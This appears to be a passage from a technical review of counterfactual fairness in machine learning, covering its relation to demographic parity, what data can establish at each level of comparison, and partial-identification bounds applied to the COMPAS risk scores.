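The models that Fawkes and colleagues examine have ancestral closure, which means that every cause of a protected attribute is also protected and no hidden factor affects both the attribute and another variable. Together with independent background variables, ancestral closure implies ignorability. Fawkes and colleagues describe it as an explicit requirement of counterfactual fairness, citing the 2017 paper.

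Silva denies this, because the paper lets a predictor use an unprotected cause of A. The paper does say that one should "typically" expect closure, a remark added after a discussion with reviewers of an earlier submission. Silva accepts blame for its confusing wording.

If a lender protects only the applicant's own race, a predictor based on the mother's race is counterfactually fair, but it fails demographic parity because the mother's race and the applicant's are strongly correlated. Protecting the mother's race as well would rule out this predictor, but it would not necessarily restore ignorability because, as Fawkes and colleagues point out, the mother's race is associated with the same social conditions one generation earlier.

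Silva is right about the definition, but the correction barely weakens the argument about selection, which Silva praises and accepts. Birth sex has no relevant causes that would also need protecting, and selection still breaks its ignorability. If anything, dropping ancestral closure strengthens Fawkes and colleagues' argument, because it adds models in which a counterfactually fair predictor can violate demographic parity.

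### The claim that the two criteria are basically equivalent

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argued for both directions of the implication between the two notions. Their Theorem 5 states that counterfactual fairness implies parity. It relies on the premise that U is independent of A, which they treat as part of what counterfactual fairness means. Silva accepts this result for models where the premise holds, but disputes Theorem 4, which states that a trivial modification can turn a predictor that satisfies parity into a counterfactually fair one.

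1. Start with a predictor f(X, A) that satisfies parity.
2. For each person, compute u = f(x, a) and call it an estimate of the background variable.
3. Define a new predictor that takes u and returns it unchanged.
4. The new predictor does not use A once u is given, so changing A while holding u fixed leaves the prediction the same. Parity also makes u independent of A, as a background variable should be.

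The new predictor gives everyone the same prediction as the old one, so it is fair only if the old one was. But u is computed from x and a, and the construction does not show that u would stay the same if the person's group changed. The second lender, who grants loans at scores of 3 and 4, satisfies parity. For Mara, the construction gives u = 1, which means a loan, and assumes that u would still be 1 if she were in group 1. But according to the loan equations, she would have scored 5 in that group, and u would be 0.

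Silva calls the mistake reification, which means treating a mathematical construct as if it were a real cause, and says that many researchers, including Silva, have made it.

Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that Nilforoshan and colleagues had shown that a predictor can satisfy parity and violate counterfactual fairness once someone specifies a causal model. They defend their theorem on the ground that their own setting starts with only a predictor and lets them build "a causal model of our choice". Part of the theorem is true on this reading. For any predictor that satisfies parity, we can pair people in the two groups who receive equal predictions and declare each to be the other's counterfactual. The next table does this for the second lender.

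| Score in group 0 | Decision | Score in group 1, loan equations | Decision | Score in group 1, pairing chosen to suit the lender | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | refused | 3 | granted | 5 | refused |
| 2 | refused | 4 | granted | 6 | refused |
| 3 | granted | 5 | refused | 3 | granted |
| 4 | granted | 6 | refused | 4 | granted |

Both models produce the same distribution of scores in each group, and A is ignorable in both, but the lender is unfair to everyone in the first model and fair to everyone in the second. The second model implies that being in group 1 would add four points to the weakest applicants' scores and nothing to the strongest applicants'. The only reason to believe this model is that it makes the lender fair.

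Silva observes that an adversary could also choose a model that fits the data but makes a given parity-satisfying predictor counterfactually unfair. Pairing the scores in the two groups at random gives such a model, unless the predictor is constant. Counterfactual fairness is therefore not equivalent to demographic parity, since whether a non-constant predictor that satisfies parity is also counterfactually fair depends on which model is true.

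Rosenblatt and Witter also compared algorithms on the law-school data. Their main benchmark takes each student's percentile within their own group and assigns the grade at that percentile of the whole population. It satisfied parity with an error of 0.921, compared with 0.936 for their version of the Level 2 predictor and 0.908 for Level 3. Level 3 clearly failed parity (p ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹⁵), and they wrote that it only "ostensibly" satisfies counterfactual fairness. But the Level 3 model assumes that the residuals are independent of race and sex, and their tests showed that the residuals were not. The data are therefore evidence against that fitted model, as Silva argues, and not against the definition. The comparison measures only parity and accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the benchmark is counterfactually fair.

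Later work is divided on whether counterfactual fairness and demographic parity are equivalent. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) treats the equivalence as established and rejects counterfactual fairness partly for that reason. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes the two with an admissions example, in which a university could satisfy parity even if the only women it admitted were those who had faced few barriers. The relation is clearest in the version by Generali Lince and colleagues with redrawn chance events, where counterfactual fairness is parity among people with the same U. If U is independent of A, averaging over U gives ordinary parity, but ordinary parity does not imply parity among people with the same U.

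### Standardised scores

Silva's counterexample to the step from parity to fairness is the predictor from the discussion of granularity that standardises each score within the person's group. X_0 and X_1 are jointly normal with correlation ρ, and A is independent of the pair. With μ_a and σ_a for the mean and standard deviation of X_a, the predictor is

Ŷ = (X − μ_A)/σ_A.

Parity holds because Ŷ has a standard normal distribution in both groups. To find the counterfactual predictions, note that Ŷ_0 and Ŷ_1 are themselves jointly normal with correlation ρ, so that

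Ŷ_1 = ρŶ_0 + √(1 − ρ²)·E,

where E is standard normal and independent of Ŷ_0. For a person in group 0 with standardised score z, consistency gives Ŷ_0 = z. Ignorability ensures that knowing the person's group tells us nothing further about E. The counterfactual prediction Ŷ_1 is therefore normal with mean ρz and variance 1 − ρ². (Silva's paper gives the mean as ρx for scores that average 1 in both groups, but that formula requires an average of 0.)

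If z = 2 and ρ = 0.5, the actual prediction is 2, and the counterfactual prediction has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.87. A college that admits everyone with a prediction of 1.5 or above takes 6.7% of each group, so parity holds. It admits this student, who would have had only a 28% chance of admission in the other group. Definition 5 requires Ŷ_1 to equal z with certainty for every z, which happens only if ρ = 1. At ρ = −1 the counterfactual prediction is also certain, but for this student it is −2.

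Neither a survey nor an experiment that assigned A at random would reveal ρ, since only one of the two scores is observed for each person. Silva explains that an equation such as X = A + U already fixes ρ, because X_0 = U and X_1 = 1 + U have a correlation of exactly 1. Such an equation can make it seem that parity alone guarantees counterfactual fairness. Suppose an analyst looks for a linear predictor λ₁A + λ₂X that is independent of A. Substituting for X gives (λ₁ + λ₂)A + λ₂U, so parity requires λ₁ = −λ₂, and the predictor is a multiple of X − A, which is U. This predictor is counterfactually fair, even though the analyst used only the data to find it.

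The predictor's fairness depended on the equation for X. If the equation is instead X = A + U_A, where U_0 and U_1 are different variables with the same distribution, the data look the same, so the analyst arrives at the same predictor. But X − A is now U_0 for a person in group 0 and would have been U_1 had that person been in group 1. The person's prediction could therefore have been different in the other group, and the predictor is no longer counterfactually fair. Silva concludes that strong causal assumptions can make parity imply counterfactual fairness, which is far less interesting than parity implying it without those assumptions.

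Parity does not imply counterfactual fairness for every predictor, even when scores have a correlation of 1. The second lender's applicants have perfectly correlated scores, but the lender still reverses every decision because its prediction rises and then falls as the score increases. For a single continuous score, parity implies counterfactual fairness if A is ignorable, people would keep their rank in the other group, and the prediction never decreases as the score rises within a group. Ŷ_0 and Ŷ_1 are then both non-decreasing functions of the same rank, and two such functions with the same distribution must agree almost everywhere.

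*Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation* (2019) builds predictors from each feature's quantile, which is a person's rank on that feature among people with the same values of its causes. These predictors satisfy demographic parity because the quantiles are independent of A. Counterfactual fairness follows only if intervening on A would leave the quantiles unchanged, an assumption the paper calls untestable. *Transport-based Counterfactual Models* takes a similar approach without structural equations, pairing scores in one group with scores in the other. It requires one group's counterfactual scores to have the same distribution as the other group's actual scores. Among the pairings that meet this requirement, it favours the one that moves scores the least, which usually preserves rank when there is a single score. Any rule that is counterfactually fair under one of these pairings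 satisfies parity, but a rule that satisfies parity may be fair under one pairing and unfair under another.

### Settings in which a group statistic is enough

*Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) identifies causal settings in which counterfactual fairness is equivalent to a statistic that an auditor can compute. Besides demographic parity, the paper considers equalized odds and calibration. Equalized odds requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group among people with the same outcome Y. Calibration requires the outcome to be equally common in every group among people with the same prediction.

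| Setting | Their example | Equivalent statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement error: A affects the recorded outcome but not the true one | Police bias affects which crimes lead to prosecution | demographic parity |
| Selection on the outcome: A and Y affect who enters the data | Illness and social status affect who has lab tests | equalized odds |
| Selection on the features: A and X affect who enters the data | Finances and group affect who uses a certain bank | calibration |

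In these settings, a counterfactually fair predictor uses only W, the part of the features that A does not affect. With measurement error, W and A are independent, so demographic parity holds. If illness and social status both affect who has lab tests, then among the people tested, social status becomes associated with illness and with W. Parity fails, but W and social status are independent among people with the same illness status, so equalized odds holds. If selection depends on the features, W and A are again associated among those selected, but A does not help predict the outcome once W is known.

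The last step does not quite establish calibration, because an auditor knows the prediction but may not know W. Calibration follows if the prediction is a probability of repayment based on W, since that probability keeps all the information in W about repayment. It may not follow if the prediction is a yes-or-no decision, which can lose some of that information. If most approved applicants in one group have a value of W associated with 60% repayment, and most in the other have a value associated with 90%, a fair lender's approved applicants will repay at different rates in the two groups.

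The theorems require three assumptions. First, the protected attribute A has no causes in common with the features or the outcome Y. Second, the association between A and Y is "purely spurious", meaning that given A and W, the remaining features carry no further information about Y. Third, the causal graph is faithful, which rules out effects that happen to cancel exactly.

Anthis and Veitch tested the results on the Adult data with an artificial protected attribute. Half the people had A = 1, and for those people the researchers set the recorded race to "Other" with probability 0.8, so that A affected one feature. They then introduced each of the three biases in turn. Their fair predictor averages an ordinary model's predictions under A = 0 and A = 1, much like the correction by Arévalo and Oliva. That average can be unfair in general, as the red-car example showed, but it is fair when the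 association is purely spurious, because the ordinary model then uses no feature that A affects. The gaps between the groups for this predictor were:

| Bias in the data | Parity | Equalized odds | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | −0.0005 | 0.0906 | −0.8158 |
| Selection on the outcome | 0.1321 | −0.0021 | 0.2225 |
| Selection on the features | 0.1428 | 0.0789 | 0.0040 |

In each row, the gap is close to zero only for the statistic that the theory identifies. An auditor who demanded parity in all three settings would have rejected a fair predictor twice. Fairness also reduced accuracy less than it seemed to. The fair predictor was less accurate than an ordinary one on the data with measurement error (77.0% versus 82.8%), but more accurate on data without that bias (82.0% versus 80.3%).

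The experiment starts from a fair predictor and checks the statistics, so it supports only one direction of the equivalence. Inferring fairness from the statistics depends on faithfulness. The theorems are therefore compatible with Silva's counterexample, in which the standardised predictor subtracts each group's mean and so cancels the effect of A exactly, which faithfulness rules out.

Faithfulness is a reasonable assumption about a predictor that nobody designed with parity in mind. It is much less plausible when someone uses existing tools for group statistics to enforce counterfactual fairness, as Anthis and Veitch also propose. An algorithm that adjusts a predictor until the groups' approval rates match can succeed by finding effects that cancel, as they do in the second lender's rule.

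## What data can establish at each level

An auditor can compute a lender's approval rates from its records, but no record shows what would have happened to an applicant had they belonged to another group. Every level of counterfactual fairness therefore needs an assumption beyond the data, and finer comparisons need stronger assumptions. If A affects the features, even a perfect experiment could not replace the assumption at the profile level and finer levels.

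### Everybody, or everybody in one group

At the population level, we need the distributions of Ŷ_0 and Ŷ_1 over everyone. If researchers could assign A at random, each arm of the trial would give one of these distributions. Without a trial, we can still get both from observed data if ignorability holds, because the predictions for the group with each value of A then have the same distribution as the whole population's predictions would have under that value.

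The group level also asks how people in group 0 would fare in group 1. Under ignorability, the answer is the same as for everybody. Without it, a trial combined with ordinary records is enough when there are two groups, because only one term in this equation is unknown:

P(Ŷ_1 = y) = P(Ŷ_1 = y | A = 0)·P(A = 0) + P(Ŷ = y | A = 1)·P(A = 1).

With the lender's original threshold of 4, a trial on the sorted applicants would show that 3/4 of them get a loan under A = 1. The records show that everyone actually in group 1 gets one, and the groups are equally large. If p is the share of group 0 who would get a loan in group 1, then 3/4 = p/2 + 1/2, so p = 1/2. Nobody in group 0 gets a loan now, so the lender is unfair at the group level. With three groups, the equation would have two unknowns, so the experimenters would also have to record each person's original group.

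Nobody can run such a trial for a person's race or sex from birth. An analyst can instead adjust for circumstances C that came before the attribute, such as the wealth of a child's parents. If A is ignorable among people with the same C, and both groups occur at every value of C, then

At the group level, data can establish how predictions for people with A = a would be distributed if A were set to a'. Suppose that Ŷ_a' is independent of A given the observed covariates C, that Ŷ_a' equals Ŷ for people with A = a', and that every value of C found among people with A = a also occurs among people with A = a'. Then P(Ŷ_a' = y | A = a) = Σ_c P(Ŷ = y | C = c, A = a')·P(C = c | A = a).

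Every term on the right-hand side comes from recorded data. C must not include features that A affects, such as the credit score, because holding them fixed would remove part of A's effect.

### The score a person would have had

For a fixed rule f(X, A), the counterfactual prediction is f(X_a', a'). The auditor therefore needs to know which X_a' goes with a person's actual score at the profile level. If A affects none of the features, X_a' equals x, and the auditor only has to run the rule on x and a'.

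Outcomes that don't follow a fixed rule, such as repayment, are almost as easy in that case. De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, works through a model in which X affects A, both affect Y, and there are no hidden common causes. In that model, the distribution of Y_a' among people with X = x is the distribution of Y among people with X = x and A = a'.

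A predictor that uses only observed non-descendants of A also avoids the problem, even if A affects other features in the file. The lender only needs to know which variables A does not affect, and the order of events usually settles this. A randomised trial alone could not quite prove that A has no effect on a variable. De Lara notes that many researchers interpret a missing arrow in a causal graph to mean that such a trial would find no difference between its arms. In the example of the two coins that always land opposite, a trial would find no difference, although A changes everybody's X.

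When A does affect X, the pairing of X_0 with X_1 matters. Suppose X = 1 means that an applicant has a permanent job, and a lender grants loans to exactly those applicants, so Ŷ = X. A is ignorable, and 30% of group 0 and 60% of group 1 have permanent jobs. It follows that P(X_0 = 1) = 0.3 and P(X_1 = 1) = 0.6. Let q be the share of people who would have a permanent job in either group. The four possible combinations then have these shares:

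| | X_1 = 0 | X_1 = 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X_0 = 0 | 0.1 + q | 0.6 − q | 0.7 |
| X_0 = 1 | 0.3 − q | q | 0.3 |

Records and trials give the totals but not q. Since no share can be negative, q lies between 0 and 0.3.

For an applicant from group 0 without a permanent job, X_0 = 0 by consistency, and by ignorability the applicant's group gives no further information about X_1. The probability that the decision would change is therefore (0.6 − q)/0.7, which lies between 0.43 and 0.86. The lender is certainly unfair to this profile, but we don't know how many of the people in it are treated unfairly. For an applicant from group 0 with a permanent job, the probability is (0.3 − q)/0.3, which can be anything from 0 to 1.

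The data determine q if we also assume that X_1 is never below X_0, meaning that anyone who would have a permanent job as a member of group 0 would also have one as a member of group 1. The share 0.3 − q must then be zero, so q = 0.3 and the two probabilities become 0.43 and 0. The next table compares this assumption with two others that fit the same data.

| How X_0 and X_1 are related | A = 0, X = 0 | A = 0, X = 1 | A = 1, X = 0 | A = 1, X = 1 |
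|---|---|---|---|---|
| X_1 is never below X_0 (q = 0.3) | 0.43 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Independent (q = 0.18) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Nobody has a job in both worlds (q = 0) | 0.86 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |

The unfairness in the first column is certain because the approval rates, which belong to the coarser levels, differ under A = 0 and A = 1, so changing A must change some people's decisions. If half of each group had permanent jobs instead, we would have the two-coin example again, where the same records fit both a lender who is fair to everybody and one who would reverse every decision if A changed. In general, if we assume only ignorability, we can use data to prove that a fixed rule is unfair, but we cannot prove that a non-constant rule is fair unless we know that A does not affect the rule's inputs.

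For a fixed rule, establishing fairness at the unit level requires nothing beyond what the profile level requires, because the two are equivalent. Claims about outcomes are harder to establish. Even if A affects no features, whether a defaulter from group 0 would have repaid in group 1 depends on the joint distribution of Y_0 and Y_1, which ignorability does not determine.

### One potential prediction but two worlds

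De Lara classes Definition 5 as a single-outcome condition, while Silva places counterfactual fairness on the highest of Pearl's three levels, beyond the reach of experiments. The two descriptions are compatible because De Lara counts the potential predictions that appear together in a formula, while Silva considers how many worlds the formula connects. P(Ŷ_1 = y | X = x, A = 0) contains only one potential prediction, but it connects two worlds because x is the person's X_0. In the example with permanent jobs, the probability therefore depends on q.

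Assuming conditional ignorability given X would remove the dependence on q, but only by turning Definition 5 into fairness through unawareness. The lender would pass that test because its rule does not use A, even though many applicants from group 0 without a permanent job would have received a different decision if they had been in group 1.

### Assumptions that fix the pairing

If we assume that X_1 is never below X_0, the data determine the joint distribution of X_0 and X_1 for a yes-or-no feature, but may not for a score with many values. The loan equations and the alternative pairing that made the second lender look fair both satisfy this assumption. Mara's score of 3 becomes a 5 under the equations and stays at 3 under the alternative, so only the equations imply that she lost the loan because of her group.

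A stronger assumption is that a single background variable drives the score and that the score always rises or always falls as that variable increases. Ma and colleagues prove that for one continuous feature, this leaves only two possible counterfactual values. When a person's group changes, their rank either stays the same or is reversed, so someone at the 90th percentile of group 0 would be at either the 90th or the 10th percentile of group 1.

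Assuming additive noise rules out the second candidate. In an equation of the form X = h(A) + U, changing A moves everyone's score by the same amount, so everyone keeps their rank. Part of this assumption is testable, because it requires the two groups' scores to have the same distribution apart from a shift. De Lara proves that for normally distributed variables, an additive equation can fit only if the variance is the same at every value of the cause. If credit scores varied more in group 1 than in group 0, we could reject the equation. But if the variances matched, we still couldn't conclude from the records that people keep their rank.

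De Lara complains that studies of counterfactual fairness often assume additive noise by default, without discussing what it implies about counterfactuals. The complaint seems justified, since Silva warns that even experts can misread an equation with additive noise.

### Models that agree on every experiment

De Lara describes in general terms which choices data leave open in models with no loops and no hidden common causes. If two such models have the same causal graph and the same distribution of observed variables, they predict the same results for every possible experiment, but they can still predict different counterfactual outcomes for the same individual.

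The main illustration is a fictitious drug trial. At dose t, patients' health is normally distributed with mean 10·sin(πt/14) and variance 1, so the mean is 7.8 at dose 4 and 9.7 at dose 6. Alice received dose 4 and her health was 5, well below average. De Lara describes three structural models that fit the trial equally well, and their equations give different answers to the question of how she would have fared at dose 6:

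| Relation between a patient's outcomes at the two doses | Alice's health at dose 6 |
|---|---|
| Patients keep their rank | 6.9 |
| Patients' ranks are reversed | 12.6 |
| The outcomes have a correlation of 0.61 | about 8.0, with a standard deviation of 0.8 |

Raising the dose from 4 to 6 improves average health by 1.9 in all three models, but in the second model it makes the healthiest patients less healthy.

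De Lara's "canonical representation" of a structural model separates what data can determine from what they cannot. It replaces each variable's equation and background variable with a joint probability distribution over the values the variable would take under each setting of its direct causes. De Lara proves that two structural models agree on every counterfactual exactly when these distributions are the same. Every such representation also corresponds to at least one structural model.

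An analyst can build the representation in two stages.

1. Estimate from data how each variable is distributed for given values of its causes.
2. Choose how a person's ranks under different settings are related, for example through a correlation between 1 (everybody keeps their rank) and −1 (ranks are reversed).

The second stage uses no data, so the analyst can try several choices without re-estimating anything. For the applicants with permanent jobs, correlations of 1, 0 and −1 reproduce the three rows of the earlier table. With three or more groups, some choices are impossible. If ranks are reversed between groups 0 and 1 and between groups 0 and 2, they must be the same in groups 1 and 2.

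De Lara applied the method to survey data on 9,915 Americans, some of whom were eligible for a 401(k), a workplace pension plan. Other researchers had estimated that eligibility had the largest effect on the financial assets of people who would have had the most without it. De Lara obtained a similar trend by assuming that people keep the same rank in assets with and without eligibility, but reversing the ranks produced the opposite trend. None of the covariates depended on eligibility, so the disagreement came entirely from the pairing of each person's two potential outcomes. De Lara concludes that one can believe in the first trend but cannot infer it from the data.

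### Several candidate models, or a range of answers

If data cannot single out one causal model, a designer could try to be fair under several. Chris Russell, Kusner and colleagues took up this idea in a second 2017 paper by considering several sets of causal assumptions. Silva, a co-author of both papers, now calls that work an "early but primitive example" of partial identification, which means reporting the range of answers that the data and assumptions allow. In 2019, Yongkai Wu and colleagues worked on bounds for counterfactual fairness when data do not determine it.

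Ma and colleagues also guard against choosing the wrong model. They train several networks to generate counterfactual features and penalise the predictor based on the network whose features make it look most unfair. Designers can adjust the strength of the penalty to trade some fairness for accuracy.

The loan scores show why a useful method has to exclude some models or tolerate some unfairness. Suppose a rule must be exactly fair under two models, one in which applicants keep their rank when their group changes and one in which their rank is reversed. An applicant from group 0 with a score of 1 would have a 3 in group 1 under the first model and a 6 under the second. An applicant from group 0 with a score of 4 would have a 6 under the first and a 3 under the second. All these scores must therefore get the same prediction, so the lender can no longer distinguish its weakest applicants from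 its strongest. If we add a model in which an applicant's scores in the two groups are independent, every pair of scores becomes possible and only a constant prediction is fair.

A range can be more useful to auditors. In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) estimate one for any data in which every variable has finitely many values.

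1. A causal discovery algorithm finds the causal graphs that are compatible with the data, and the analyst uses background knowledge to discard implausible ones.
2. For each remaining graph, a sampling algorithm repeatedly draws complete structural models that fit the records and computes the fairness measure in each.
3. The analyst reports the interval that contains the middle 95% of the results.

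The second step seems to require a search through every possible kind of background variable. Rho and colleagues prove that background variables with a limited number of values are enough to reproduce both the data and the fairness measure. For four linked yes-or-no variables, 17 values are enough. In a simulation with 50,000 records, the intervals for the direct, indirect and spurious effects of A all contained the true values. (A spurious effect is an association that comes from shared causes.)

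They then examined COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores American defendants' risk of reoffending. They counted a score above 5 out of 10 as high and estimated how the probability of a high score would change for people with a given actual profile, the comparison that Definition 5 requires.

| Actual profile | Change | Charge | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30, more than two prior offences | to over 30 | misdemeanour | 0.03 to 0.37 |
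| Under 30, more than two prior offences | to over 30 | felony | 0.01 to 0.25 |
| Woman, at most two prior offences | to man | misdemeanour | 0.08 to 0.47 |
| Woman, at most two prior offences | to man | felony | −0.06 to 0.31 |
| Woman, more than two prior offences | to man | misdemeanour | −0.36 to 0.07 |
| Woman, more than two prior offences | to man | felony | −0.41 to −0.02 |

Four of the six intervals exclude zero, which suggests that COMPAS is unfair to those profiles, though the size of the effect is very uncertain. For young defendants with fewer prior offences, the sampling did not converge well enough to give a result.

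An interval that excludes zero is weaker evidence here than in an ordinary survey. For the applicants from group 0 who have permanent jobs, the probability of a changed decision can be anything from 0 to 1. If a sampler treated every value of q as equally likely, its 95% interval would run from 0.025 to 0.975. This interval excludes zero even though the data are consistent with perfect fairness to these applicants, and more records would not change it. Rho and colleagues note that an analyst can approximate the worst-case bounds by taking the smallest and largest sampled values. Two of the COMPAS intervals end within 0.02 of zero, so wider bounds could easily include zero.

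The result for race depends even more on assumptions. The graph that Rho and colleagues settled on has no causal path from race to the score, not even through a defendant's criminal record. The effect of race is therefore zero, so they conclude that COMPAS satisfies counterfactual fairness with respect to race. Yet African-American defendants received high scores about 25 percentage points more often than others. If race were ignorable, that gap would prove COMPAS unfair. Under their graph, the whole gap comes from hidden causes that race and the score share. Rho and colleagues argue that this spurious effect should count as unfair too, but a court told only that COMPAS is counterfactually fair would not learn about it. Anyone who thinks that policing or sentencing depends on race would reject the graph.

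### Dawid's objection

In 2000, the statistician Philip Dawid called counterfactual assumptions "metaphysical", because no possible experiment could refute some of their most general implications. Dawid wanted to restrict causal analysis to the effects of interventions. This restriction would allow the population-level fairness comparison but exclude the profile-level one whenever A affects the features.

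Holland objected that nobody can assign race or sex. De Lara argues that a limit would remain even if researchers agreed on a way to assign race at random. Their trial could test the arrows in a causal graph, but it could not show how the same person would have fared with a different race.

Kusner and colleagues cited Dawid when they called the untestable parts of their models conjectures, and they asked readers to revise such models if new measurements contradicted them. Silva shares Dawid's dislike of unnecessary counterfactuals but reports that even Dawid accepts that some problems need them. Silva would like more work on ranges of answers, which require fewer untestable assumptions. Ranges do not fully answer Dawid's objection, because even the statement that at least 43% of certain applicants would have received a different decision presupposes that each of them has a definite job status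 in a counterfactual world.

De Lara replies that people define harm, credit and individual fairness through counterfactuals, so giving up counterfactuals would mean giving up those concepts. No data can determine the pairing, so analysts should choose one openly and explain why. This is better than hiding the choice in an additive equation, but it changes what a finding of fairness means. Suppose a lender assumes that people keep their rank, since that seems a reasonable convention. For a single continuous score, "counterfactually fair" then means that applicants with the same rank in their own groups get the same prediction. An auditor can check that rule on real applicants without any counterfactuals. The rule may be a good one, but Mara cannot learn from a convention what would have happened to her, which is what she asked.

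Evidence about how a score is produced can sometimes help her. If the credit bureau's formula adds two points for membership of group 1 and uses nothing else that depends on group, anyone who reads it can work out that her 3 would have been a 5. The assumption is much more speculative when the gap comes from schooling, work and family life, as it usually does with race and sex.
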